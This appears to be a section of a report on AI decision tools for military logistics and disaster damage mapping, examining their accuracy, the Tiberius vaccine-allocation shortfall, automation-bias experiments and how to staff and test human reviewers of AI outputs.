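The Pentagon is testing several tools that would do this kind of planning on a much larger scale. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the U.S. military, started the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool in August 2025 with the commands for the Indo-Pacific and North America and the Defense Logistics Agency. Jamison (2026), in *ASI, Watchtower Labs Secure DIU AI Logistics Prototype Contracts*, reports that these organizations want the tool to forecast needs and manage distribution weeks ahead in a large war, including when communications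 are degraded. They also want it to offer several courses of action, identify risks and let planners ask what-if questions.

The requirements also call for "agentic workflows" that adapt to real-time data, according to ExecutiveGov. The difficulties described earlier in testing software that acts in many steps therefore apply to this tool too.

Two companies, Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs, are building prototypes, and military users will keep giving feedback until at least March 2027, according to Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026). Lt. Col. James Toomey, a logistics planner at Northern Command, says in the article that AI can assess a disruption such as a closed port and recommend a solution in seconds, while a group with a spreadsheet would need days or weeks. This is one officer's estimate of speed,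 and the article gives no test results or measure of how good the recommendations are.

Toomey also expects the tool to reduce bias, because officers who have worked hard on a plan want it to be chosen. He is probably right about the officers, but the software compares plans using goals people chose and stock reports people wrote. Bias can enter through either one and be harder to notice there.

Northern Command also wants a "sandbox", a separate environment where planners can try out events such as the loss of a rail line. This would suit the sensitivity check well if planners include bad stock reports among the events. A sandbox that starts with perfect data would test the plan against a closed port, but not against a wrong stock report like the one for the battery that has 250 rounds.

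### The Marine Corps logistics decision engine

The Pacific trial of Manifest, which Tagup calls a "logistics decision engine", runs under a modified contract worth $2.1 million. Marine Corps Forces, Pacific, wants to use the software to compare courses of action by their effect on readiness, cost and operational risk. Tagup's chief executive told Defense One that theatre headquarters have generally planned without detailed records, such as the full maintenance history of every vehicle, and that Manifest can use them. These records should improve demand forecasts if they are accurate, but any wrong diagnoses in them would carry over into the forecasts.

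Users can ask Manifest questions in plain language through an interface called Argus, which adds another possible source of error. If a planner asks what happens "if the port closes", meaning for three weeks, and the software assumes three days, the answer may be correct for the wrong scenario. The screen should therefore show the assumptions next to the result.

Defense One reports no results from the theatre test. The savings Tagup claims in medical logistics don't show whether supplies arrived before a unit ran out.

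A smaller project may produce useful evidence sooner. Tagup has announced that the Marines' 1st Maintenance Battalion will use Manifest to decide whether to repair a broken engine or transmission itself, give it to a contractor or send it to a depot. The software predicts the cost and turnaround time of each option. After each repair, the battalion can compare the forecast with the actual cost and turnaround time, although it won't learn what the rejected options would have cost.

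For the larger tools, the comparison with a staff working by hand, described earlier, would be most useful at a training centre. Observers there could count the real stocks during an exercise, save each LOGSTAT with its time of arrival, and compare both sets of plans with the counts. This would show how many units each plan would have left short and how many of those shortages came from the reports.

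## Using damage maps and allocation tools in disaster response

After an earthquake, the first rescue crews have to leave before anyone can count the collapsed buildings, so they often rely on a damage map made from overhead pictures. According to *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft's report on its own mapping software, humanitarian organisations use such maps to decide where to send search teams, how much shelter to bring and how to route aid.

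### How a model labels a building

Many models compare two satellite images of the same place, one from before the disaster and one from after. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Software finds the buildings in the earlier image or loads outlines from an existing map.
2. It lays the outlines over the later image.
3. A neural network, trained on buildings that people have labelled, compares the images and estimates the damage at each pixel.
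4. The software combines the pixels inside each outline into one label for the building.

Some models classify only the image taken after the disaster, because a recent one from before it may not exist. With HASTE, an analyst marks some of the intact and damaged buildings in the new image. The software trains a small model on that image and calculates what share of each building's pixels look damaged. Someone still has to choose how large that share must be for the map to show a building as damaged.

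The labels often follow the Joint Damage Scale. "Minor damage" includes missing roof tiles, "major damage" includes a partly collapsed wall or roof, and "destroyed" includes buildings that have completely collapsed or are no longer there. The scale also has a "no damage" label and an "un-classified" label for outlines with no visible building inside.

### From xView2 to later disasters

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office now testing the Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, launched xView2, a public competition to build models that find buildings in images and grade their damage. The images came from a dataset with over 800,000 labelled buildings, and *xBD* (2019) describes how disaster response specialists helped write the dataset's damage scale. Finding the buildings counted for 30 percent of the score and grading the damage for 70 percent, according to *xFBD* (2022). The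 later section on moving tools between relief and combat covers the rules for technology shared between the two.

High scores on the xBD dataset can be misleading. *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset* (2024) notes that the test images come from disasters that are also in the training data, so the two sets aren't independent. Robinson and colleagues cite a study of 13 disasters in which models trained on past events lost accuracy on a new one. Most buildings in the dataset are also intact, and *Building Damage Detection using Satellite Images and Patch-Based Transformer Methods* (2026) warns that a model trained on such uneven data can favour the "no damage" label.

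Microsoft addresses this problem by training a new model for each disaster. Its researchers have done this for 31 events since early 2023, using HASTE or its predecessors. After the wildfire in Lahaina, Hawaii, in August 2023, they received images at 9 am and delivered a map by 1 pm. The table gives recall (the share of damaged buildings found) and precision (the share of damage labels that were correct) for other responses.

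| Response | Recall | Precision | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling Fork tornado, Mississippi, 2023 | 80% | 86% | Field data |
| Earthquakes in Turkey, 2023, health facilities only | 43% | Not given | Ground truth, by outside researchers |
| Hurricane Melissa, Black River, Jamaica, 2025 | 96% | 82% | A person's reading of the images |
| Hurricane Melissa, Montego Bay, Jamaica, 2025 | 86% | 71% | A person's reading of the images |
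| Hurricane Melissa, St. Elizabeth, Jamaica, 2025 | 76% | 91% | A person's reading of the images |

The Jamaican figures are weaker evidence than they look, because a person studying the same picture as the model would also miss a collapsed interior under an intact roof.

In Turkey, the map would have shown 57 of every 100 damaged health facilities as intact. Robinson and colleagues attribute this partly to rubble that fell outside a building's outline and so didn't count towards its damage. When the outside researchers grouped the predictions by area, recall rose to 71 percent, but false alarms also increased. A map like this may therefore be good enough for deciding which neighbourhood needs a medical team, but not for deciding that a particular clinic is safe to use.

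### What a missed building costs

Overall accuracy is as misleading for damage maps as it was for gearboxes. In this invented district of 1,000 buildings, 50 are destroyed:

| | Labelled destroyed | Labelled standing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really destroyed | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Really standing | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The map is 96 percent accurate, but a map that labelled every building as standing would score 95 percent and find nobody.

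If a crew needs half an hour to reach and check a building, checking the 50 flagged buildings takes 25 crew-hours and finds 30 destroyed ones. Each false alarm wastes half an hour. The 20 missed buildings are among the 950 that were not flagged. Visiting all 950 would take 475 crew-hours, or about 24 for each destroyed building found. Without those visits, anyone trapped in a missed building has to wait until a neighbour calls for help or a crew happens to pass.

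With a lower threshold, the map might flag 45 of the destroyed buildings and 155 standing ones. Its accuracy would fall to 84 percent, but it would be more useful for a rescue. The 150 extra visits would take 75 crew-hours and find 15 more destroyed buildings, or 5 crew-hours for each one found. Crews can start with the buildings most likely to be destroyed, so the extra flags need not delay those visits.

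Other uses of the same map need a different threshold. The drone company FlyGuys (2026) says that after Typhoon Sinlaku hit the Northern Mariana Islands, the American Red Cross used AI damage data to issue grants to people whose homes were destroyed or had major damage. A wrong "minor damage" label could cost a family the grant, although an appeal could correct it. FlyGuys says the assessment covered 4,135 homes and was complete ten days after landfall, but its announcement gives no error rate.

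When deciding which houses to demolish, marking a repairable house as beyond repair is worse than missing one that is. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) cites a National Academies study of Hurricane Laura, which struck Louisiana in 2020. People, not software, mislabelled drone pictures of damaged houses, which led to repairable houses being demolished. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. A model trained on similar labels would repeat the mistakes faster.

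### Drone maps after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Robin Murphy, Thomas Manzini and others at Texas A&M University developed CLARKE, as the system is now called, for use with small drones. Each pixel of a drone image typically covers 2 to 5 centimetres of ground, compared with 30 to 50 in a satellite image, so a model trained on satellite images doesn't work well on drone images. The training data came from *CRASAR-U-DROIDs* (2024), for which 130 people labelled buildings and reviewers checked the labels in two stages.

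Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, trained eight models on small-drone (sUAS) images of 17,624 buildings. They tested the models on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in the training data, which is a harder and more realistic test than xView2's. The best model had a macro F1 score of 0.554. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and macro F1 gives each damage label equal weight, so a model can't score well just by recognising intact buildings. Random guessing scored 0.175, so the model had clearly learned something, but it was far from reliable enough to decide what should be done about an individual house.

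The team used this model in Florida's response to Debby and Helene in 2024. They believe this was the first operational use of such a system with drone images. The model processed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes, and the researchers inspected all the output before sending any to emergency managers.

Many of the problems arose outside the model. In *Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025) report waiting about a day after each flight for the images, because wireless links were weak and other work took priority. In one case, somebody had to carry the data out by hand.

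At Dekle Beach, the field team shrank the image to send it sooner. Each pixel then covered 25.3 centimetres, which made the image far coarser than the training images. The researchers judged the resulting labels invalid and withheld them. When they later ran the model on the full-size image, 82.6 percent of the labels changed.

The total of 415 buildings seems to include Dekle Beach, since the amount of data reported for Helene equals the combined amount from its two flights. If so, labels for fewer buildings, perhaps about 370, reached emergency managers. The deployment is evidence of speed but not of accuracy, because the researchers did not measure how many of those labels were correct.

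Some of the output was also in a form that few people could use. One mapping specialist at the emergency operations centre soon had too much work, so the researchers added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses.

The team later trained 91 disaster practitioners from 57 agencies. The course covered the system's limits and the direction of its usual errors, but the practitioners asked only one question about how well the model performed. They cared more about whether the output fitted their existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season and 11 said "maybe". The number of agencies with trained users has since risen to 63 (Texas A&M, 2026).

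Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers need new measures, such as how much sooner and better managers make decisions. That seems right, but managers still need to know how many destroyed buildings the map misses so they can choose a threshold and decide how many buildings to check.

### Outlines in the wrong place

A model can interpret an image correctly and still give a building the wrong label if the building's outline is misplaced and covers the ground beside it. In *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2024) measured 21,619 outlines in drone images from nine disasters and found that they were offset from their buildings by about 2.8 metres on average. For a house 10 metres wide, a sideways error of that size would put more than a quarter of the outline off the house.

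The outlines were misaligned by different distances and in different directions within a single image, so moving them all together doesn't fix the problem. At Dekle Beach, the researchers made 13 corrections by hand to realign 46 outlines, and 39.1 percent of the labels changed. In a later paper, they called this a loss of performance, but the comparison showed only that the labels were different, not which were right. Correcting outlines takes time, so a team in a hurry may send the map uncorrected.

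### Disagreement between drones and satellites

To test whether damage labels depend on the type of image, researchers compared the labels people had assigned to the same 15,814 buildings in drone and satellite images from Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. Both sets of labels used the Joint Damage Scale. For 29 percent of the buildings, the drone label differed from every available satellite label. The figure was 32 percent when the researchers used only the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone flight. Labels from pairs of satellite images of the same building differed only 7.4 percent of the time, so ordinary inconsistency in labeling explains little of the difference between drone and satellite labels.

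The satellite labels showed less damage than the drone labels. Among buildings with "major damage" in the drone images, more than twice as many had a satellite label of "no damage" or "minor damage" as "major damage". Only the number of destroyed buildings was about the same in both.

The drone's sharper pictures aren't necessarily more reliable, because nobody compared either set with inspections on the ground, and both kinds of image can miss flood damage inside a house. Manzini and colleagues therefore argue against training a model on labels from one kind of image and using it on the other. They also question the value of a 10-point gain on a benchmark when the labels disagree by 29 points.

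### The 2026 exercise

In May 2026, drone teams in Florida and Missouri practised sending pictures to a central team that used CLARKE, which by then had a different model. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues (2026) call the building tool mature in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment*. It scored 0.834 on micro F1, which here is the share of buildings labelled correctly. But only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage, so labelling every building "no damage" could have scored up to about 0.90. The result doesn't show that the tool can find destroyed buildings, and the researchers say the exercise was a poor test of the model.

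The road tool marked 35.3 percent of the road length as damaged when the true figure was about 5 percent, and at one site it marked nearly 80 percent as totally damaged. Misplaced road lines, shadows and dark tar caused errors. A convoy planner who trusted that map would send trucks on long detours around undamaged roads. Manzini and colleagues say the tool isn't ready for use.

Processing the images took 3.5 minutes on average, but uploading them took about an hour, even with the wireless network intact, so a faster model would save very little time. The researchers recommend running the software on computers kept with the drone teams, although someone skilled in machine learning would still have to examine the results.

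### Checks in the field

Responders can compare damage maps made from two image sources and send someone to check the buildings where they disagree. Maps from drone and satellite images could disagree on about 300 buildings in a district of 1,000, so crews should start with those that one map shows as destroyed and the other as standing. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both sets of images show roofs from above. A photograph from the street or a call from a resident adds evidence that neither set contains. A second satellite image from weeks later is less useful. In Toamasina, Madagascar, many buildings that HASTE labelled as damaged in February 2026 appeared undamaged in March, and Robinson and colleagues can't tell how much of the change came from repairs rather than errors.

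To find destroyed buildings that the map missed, crews also have to visit some that it shows as standing. In the invented district, a random sample of 100 of those 950 buildings would contain about two destroyed ones, which would suggest that the map had missed about 19 in total. The sample would have an 11 percent chance of containing none, so finding none doesn't prove that the map is complete. The sample has to be random because crews who check only the streets they already work in may never visit the places where the map is wrong. At half an hour per visit, the sample takes 50 crew-hours. While people may still be trapped, those hours are probably better spent on the flagged buildings, but the sample is worth the time before anyone uses the map to divide up aid.

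Damage maps need an "unknown" label for buildings hidden from view. After Hurricane Melissa, cloud hid 65,000 of the 110,000 building outlines in Black River, and HASTE marked them as unknown. If the map had shown them as intact, a ranking of districts by damage would have placed Black River too low. CLARKE's "un-classified" label doesn't serve this purpose, because it means that no building is visible. In the 2026 exercise, CLARKE gave that label to an intact factory.

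Relief teams should visit or rephotograph every building marked "unknown". No relief force could visit 65,000 buildings, but drones can often fly beneath the cloud and photograph them. Crews can then visit the buildings that are still unknown, starting with hospitals and shelters.

### Tiberius and the missing vaccine doses

Once planners know what each place needs, an allocation tool can divide scarce supplies among those places. The US program Operation Warp Speed used a tool named Tiberius to distribute COVID-19 vaccines. GAO describes the program as a partnership between the health and defence departments, so the military shared the lead. An Army general, Gustave Perna, was its chief operating officer.

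Palantir built Tiberius, according to FedScoop's *Unusable and unused vaccine systems hinder Biden’s COVID-19 response*. The Pentagon says the software combined census figures, vaccine tracking records and data from logistics companies. It was used by 64 states, territories and large cities to decide where to send their vaccine doses.

In December 2020, states found that they could order fewer doses than Tiberius had shown the week before. In *States thought they would get more COVID vaccines*, Wilner (2020) reports that, according to an unnamed federal official, the figures were for planning and were not official allocations, and nobody had made this clear to the states. The report's headline, however, attributed the difference to wrong numbers in a Pentagon system. Tuccille, in *the great vaccine fiasco*, quotes Perna as saying, "It was a planning error, and I am responsible."

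The planners had probably expected too much vaccine. On 10 November, Health Secretary Alex Azar said that Pfizer would deliver about 20 million doses a month from the end of November. An NPR analysis carried by Michigan Public (2021) found that Pfizer was more than a month behind that schedule, and that Warp Speed officials hadn't known there was a problem. The last of the doses due by 27 November under the contract arrived in mid-January.

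Pfizer said in December that it had no production problems and no shipments on hold. Both accounts could be true if Pfizer was shipping every dose it had ready but had fewer ready than expected under the contract. But NPR's analysis covers the contract, not the weekly forecasts in Tiberius.

The software may have worked from a wrong number, as with the battery that reported 400 rounds. If planners expect a million vaccine doses, a tool that divides them by population gives 30,000 to a state with 3 percent of the people. If only 600,000 arrive, the state gets 18,000. By then, it may already have arranged clinics for 12,000 more people than it has doses for.

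The official statements therefore point to planning and poor communication. They neither mention nor rule out a calculation error in Tiberius. The unnamed official also told Wilner that the Tiberius numbers "should be correct" in future, without saying what had made them wrong. No published figure shows how many of the missing doses were due to the software and how many to the planners.

Dated records from inside the program could settle the question if they included the supply forecast that planners entered each week, the allocation that Tiberius calculated for each state, and the number of doses released. If the allocations add up to the forecast and follow the agreed formula, the software worked correctly and the forecast was too high. If they don't, investigators should look for a software fault or a manual change.

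The states' misunderstanding would have been easier to prevent. Tiberius could have marked every figure as a forecast or a confirmed allocation, with the date of its last change, so state officials would have known which doses they could safely promise.

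## Choosing reviewers and measuring what they catch

A state official looking at a vaccine forecast in Tiberius could check whether the state's share matched its population. Checking whether the doses would exist required information from Pfizer, which state offices probably didn't have. To review an AI output properly, a person needs enough skill to recognise a wrong answer, information that didn't come from the tool, enough time, and the authority to reject it.

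| Output | Suitable reviewer | Information from outside the tool | Effect of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure forecast | Mechanic or vibration analyst who knows the part | Physical inspection, raw sensor readings | Another inspection before the aircraft flies |
| Repair answer | Mechanic qualified on that vehicle | Current manual, the vehicle's data plate | Work stops until a specialist answers |
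| Supply or transport plan | Logistics or movement planner | A fresh count, a call to the unit, road reports | The previous order stands, or the convoy waits |
| Damage map or allocation list | Image analyst for the map, supply planner for the list | Street photographs, confirmed deliveries | The building becomes "unknown", or the quantity provisional |

A reviewer who knows the job is probably a better choice than one who only knows AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine gave tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend to workers from Amazon's online task marketplace, who tend to work as fast as possible. All four that found no bias gave experts work that suited them. The experts may have cared more about the result, so the comparison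 doesn't show whether knowledge or motivation made the difference. Either way, a unit should test its reviewers on their own kind of work.

Reviewers can be given authority on paper that they can't use in practice. If a sergeant may "raise concerns" about a convoy but needs a colonel's consent to stop it, the sergeant can't refuse in the time available. The refusal has to take effect at once, and the sergeant's superiors can overrule it afterwards under their own names.

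### Operator, specialist, commander and engineer

Suppose a planning tool diverts an ammunition convoy from one artillery battery to another. The operator is the transport officer who sends the trucks. An ammunition specialist checks the stock figures and the schedule. The commander decides whether the first battery can go six hours without resupply, which depends on the state of the battle. If the software misread a stock report, an engineer has to fix the software.

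A transport officer under pressure to get trucks moving is a poor judge of whether to hold them, so someone else should do the specialist's check. The commander's approval can't replace that check either, because a commander who signs before anyone has confirmed the stocks accepts a risk without being told what it is.

Engineers know how the software fails, but may not know how units use it. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a Patriot air-defence computer that tracked missiles less precisely after running continuously for a long time. Technical specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to leave the computer on that long. Engineers therefore need to hear from operators as well as reviewers, and they should receive every refusal along with the inputs that led to it.

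A small unit may have only one mechanic to do two of these jobs. It can still send the software's riskiest answers to a remote specialist, or have the mechanic write down a diagnosis before seeing the software's.

### How aircraft mechanics sign off repairs

A red X in a U.S. Army helicopter's records means that the helicopter is unfit to fly. After fixing the fault, the mechanic signs for the work. An authorised person, usually a technical inspector who didn't do the work, then examines the repair and signs to clear the red X. A circled red X means that the helicopter may fly under stated limits until mechanics can fix the fault. The Army uses similar symbols for ground vehicles.

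A repair that began with an answer from AIAM needs the same inspection as any other. The inspector should take the standard from the manual, because an inspector who relies on the same AIAM answer as the mechanic isn't checking the repair independently.

The most useful feature to copy is that the helicopter stays on the ground when nobody acts, so an overworked inspector causes a delay rather than a crash. A planning tool can do the opposite and put each recommendation into effect unless someone objects in time. Where an error could kill, the software should wait for a signature. But holding every change to a ration delivery would probably do more harm than the errors it prevented.

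Requiring a named person to sign is also worth copying. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. This gives some support for making one person answerable, but it doesn't show how many errors a signature would prevent.

Other parts of the inspection procedure don't work as well for supply plans. An inspector can measure a bolt's torque and compare it with the published value. The reviewer of a supply plan can confirm that the load fits the truck, but can't certify a forecast that a battery will fire 60 rounds an hour. When signing, the reviewer should therefore list the facts they confirmed and leave the forecasts marked as forecasts.

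A mechanic who misreads a torque table endangers one helicopter, but an AI assistant that makes the same mistake may give the wrong torque to every unit that asks. When an inspector finds such an error, someone has to trace the earlier jobs that used the answer and ground those aircraft until inspectors have checked them.

### Lower standards in battle

Battle damage repair is quick, often temporary work that gets damaged equipment moving or fighting again. Mechanics may bypass a leaking cooling line or take a part from a wreck. The commander may accept a repair below the peacetime manual's standard, because a vehicle that can't move may put its crew in more danger than a rough repair. The commander accepts it only for a limited time, such as one mission or the drive back to a workshop. Mechanics mark the temporary repair and replace it with a permanent one as soon as they can.

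A repair assistant trained on or linked to ordinary manuals may return an eight-hour procedure that needs a part the unit doesn't have. If the soldier asks for something faster, a language model may generate a made-up shortcut. The reviewer should accept a field repair only if it comes from approved battle damage instructions or from a qualified mechanic who says it is their own judgement. The records should also label it as a field repair, so that nobody trains a failure-forecasting model on a bypassed cooling system as if it were a normal one.

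A commander could accept a supply plan on similar terms when there is no time for a full review. But the mechanic knows which cooling line is missing, while a commander who skips a review doesn't know whether anything is wrong. The approval should list the skipped checks and an expiry time, for example "stocks unconfirmed at two batteries, valid until 18:00". Staff can then confirm the stocks while the convoy is on the road and turn it around by radio if necessary.

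### Experiments with wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants saw pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

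People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among those with some background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. That is plausible, but the figures combine switches to right answers with switches to wrong ones, so they don't measure how often the advice led people into error. They are still a reason to test reviewers after a short AI course instead of assuming the course made them more careful.

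In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The results on advice cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
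| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice when the advice was wrong (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Didn't switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The public scored 52 percent in practice, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. However, the modelled rates account for practice scores, and the cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Their training may explain this, but so may other differences between volunteers at a military academy in 2025 and members of the public in 2022.

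The last row probably overstates how often people reject good advice, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion. The cadets' figure comes from 516 trials, close to the roughly 519 easy rounds in which they received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. For the same reason, the figures for wrong advice may be too low, since a cadet whose first answer was already wrong couldn't switch from right to wrong.

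The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The advice was equally likely to be wrong under both descriptions, so the description was no guide to accuracy. It is sensible for reviewers to respond to test results, but they need the tool's measured error rate for their kind of task rather than a label that calls it "tested".

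Automated advice can also reduce discussion within a team. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked less before deciding. Two officers at one screen may therefore provide less than two independent checks. Having each officer write down an answer before they discuss it would keep their judgements separate.

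### Patriot and Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. The two have similar automatic modes, but the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics described Patriot training as rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, Patriot wasn't in its fully automatic mode, and a person confirmed the mistaken target.

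Breaking Defense reports that the second aircraft, a U.S. Navy F-18, was lost after the Army introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. It quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, as calling an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system".

Real threats were also rare. In the first 30 days, Patriot batteries faced nine missile attacks that they might have had to counter, against 41,000 aircraft sorties, according to Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications*. A system that mistook one sortie in 1,000 for a missile would raise 41 false alarms, more than four for each real attack. Forecasts of rare gearbox failures can also produce more false alarms than correct warnings.

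The Navy gave people a larger role in Aegis. Several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the identification equipment might malfunction. But in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian ships, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a military aircraft descending, although Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing.

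These cases can't show how much of the difference came from doctrine, since the crews, threats and stress also differed. They show that a person asked to confirm a system's output can accept a wrong one or reject a correct one. Kahn and colleagues add a British case closer to supply work, in which the Post Office's faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. An investigator who finds that a depot's stock doesn't match the computer should therefore check the software before accusing the clerk.

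### People who reject the software

In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part in two experiments with a detailed replica of a targeting aid. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were strongly averse to the algorithm, especially when many civilians might be harmed, and showed no general tendency to trust it too much. Features that explained the recommendations reduced the aversion.

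Such features help only if people accept more right advice without also accepting more wrong advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. For a supply plan, showing when the stock was last counted would be more useful than having a language model write a persuasive paragraph, because the reviewer can act on the date.

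People may also ignore the software altogether. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, which reports on realistic simulations, concludes that users may not always consider an aid's data at all. Its *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts* adds that little evidence supports the assumption that AI labels on a screen reduce errors.

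Most of these experiments concern shooting. A planner deciding whether to delay fuel faces less moral pressure, more paperwork and usually more time, so the rates may be quite different. The finding most likely to apply to logistics is that a unit can't assume its reviewers trust the AI too much or too little, and has to test for both.

### When a reviewer makes the result better

Suppose a tool is wrong in a share p of cases. A reviewer catches a share c of the errors but also overturns a share f of the correct answers, each time substituting something worse. Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if:

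p × c > (1 − p) × f

If the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and the reviewer catches 70 percent of its errors, review reduces total errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than about 3.7 percent of the tool's correct outputs. If developers reduce the tool's error rate to 1 percent, that limit falls to about 0.7 percent. A reviewer who improved the old version's results could therefore make the new version's results worse, even while catching the same share of errors and wrongly changing the same share of correct outputs.

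*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and similarly found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. It also tended to hurt on decisions and do better on creating content. Few of those tasks resemble military supply, but the pattern supports using people where they have information the software lacks, such as what a battery commander has just said by radio.

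Reviewers can also do less damage if refusing an order leads to a second check rather than straight to a replacement. A planner who doubts a fuel order can call the battalion, and if the order turns out to be right, all that is lost is the time spent on the call.

### Too many changes to check

A tool that replans continuously might make 120 changes an hour. Three reviewers splitting that work would have 90 seconds for each change. If a real check takes 4 minutes, each reviewer can complete 15 an hour and the team 45, or 37.5 percent of the changes. Checking all of them would take eight reviewers working without a break.

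If the three reviewers keep spending 4 minutes on each change, 300 changes will be waiting after four hours, which will take them another 6 hours 40 minutes to check. The hourly average also doesn't show sudden peaks. If a bridge closes and the tool makes 60 changes in ten minutes, the team can check only seven or eight of them in that time.

Some of the reviewers' work is avoidable. If the tool changes one truck's route four times in an hour, reviewers need to check only the version in force when the truck leaves. Releasing changes in batches would remove many of the remaining checks, but it would also slow the response.

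The team should begin the remaining checks where they would prevent the most harm. The figures below are invented and measure harm in hours of delay, as in the earlier comparison of a tool with staff.

| Type of change | Changes an hour | Chance of error | Harm of one error | Average harm an hour without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition or medical supplies diverted from a unit | 10 | 5% | 100 hours | 50 hours |
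| New route through a threatened area | 15 | 4% | 50 hours | 30 hours |
| Different quantity of fuel | 20 | 3% | 20 hours | 12 hours |
| Everything else | 75 | 2% | 2 hours | 3 hours |

The team can check 45 changes. The first three rows contain that many and account for 92 of the 95 hours of harm. If reviewers catch 70 percent of the errors in these changes, they prevent about 64 hours of harm. Checking 45 changes chosen at random would prevent about 25 hours. If some checks take longer than others, the team should rank changes by the harm prevented per minute of checking.

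The ranking depends on guesses about the 75 changes that nobody checks. The team could use five of its 45 hourly checks on a random sample of these changes, giving up about 3 hours' worth of coverage in the fuel row. Over 24 hours, the sample would contain 120 changes and should include two or three errors if the 2 percent estimate is right. Ten errors would show that the estimate was much too low. Someone should also add up the small changes at each depot, since 30 withdrawals that each look harmless can empty a depot.

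The tool's confidence is a weak basis for choosing what to review, because it can report high confidence in a wrong answer. Withholding uncertain answers can also lead to mistakes. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), participants judged patient cases, first without AI and then with it. Some saw every AI prediction, and others saw a version that withheld some. Withholding reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which people miss a condition that is present. A supply screen that leaves uncertain shortages blank might likewise lead people to miss real ones, so it should show "not assessed" and add those units to the list to call.

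### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

Nobody knows how many real errors a reviewer has missed, because the missed ones look like approvals. Seeded errors solve this problem by giving the tester a known number to find. A test could go like this:

1. A tester outside the review team collects mistakes from past operations, such as stale stock counts, wrong vehicle variants and overloaded trucks.
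2. The tester puts similar mistakes into copies of real outputs and mixes them with outputs known to be correct.
3. Reviewers work through the mixture at their normal speed, without knowing which items are seeded.
4. The tester records the share of seeded errors that they catch and the share of correct items that they reject.
5. The tester removes every seeded item and confirms that none has reached a unit.

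The last step matters most if the test uses the live queue. Software should block seeded items from release even when a reviewer approves them. For repairs, old cases or a training vehicle are safer, because a planted torque value used on a real helicopter could make it crash.

If reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeded errors, their measured rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 55 to 82 percent by the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples. That range is too wide for some decisions. In the earlier planning example, a check that caught 80 percent of the tool's errors made the tool better than the staff however much harm an error did, but a check that caught 60 percent did not, and both values lie inside the range. If reviewers catch 112 of 160, the rate is still 70 percent, but the range narrows to about 62 to 77 percent, which rules out 80.

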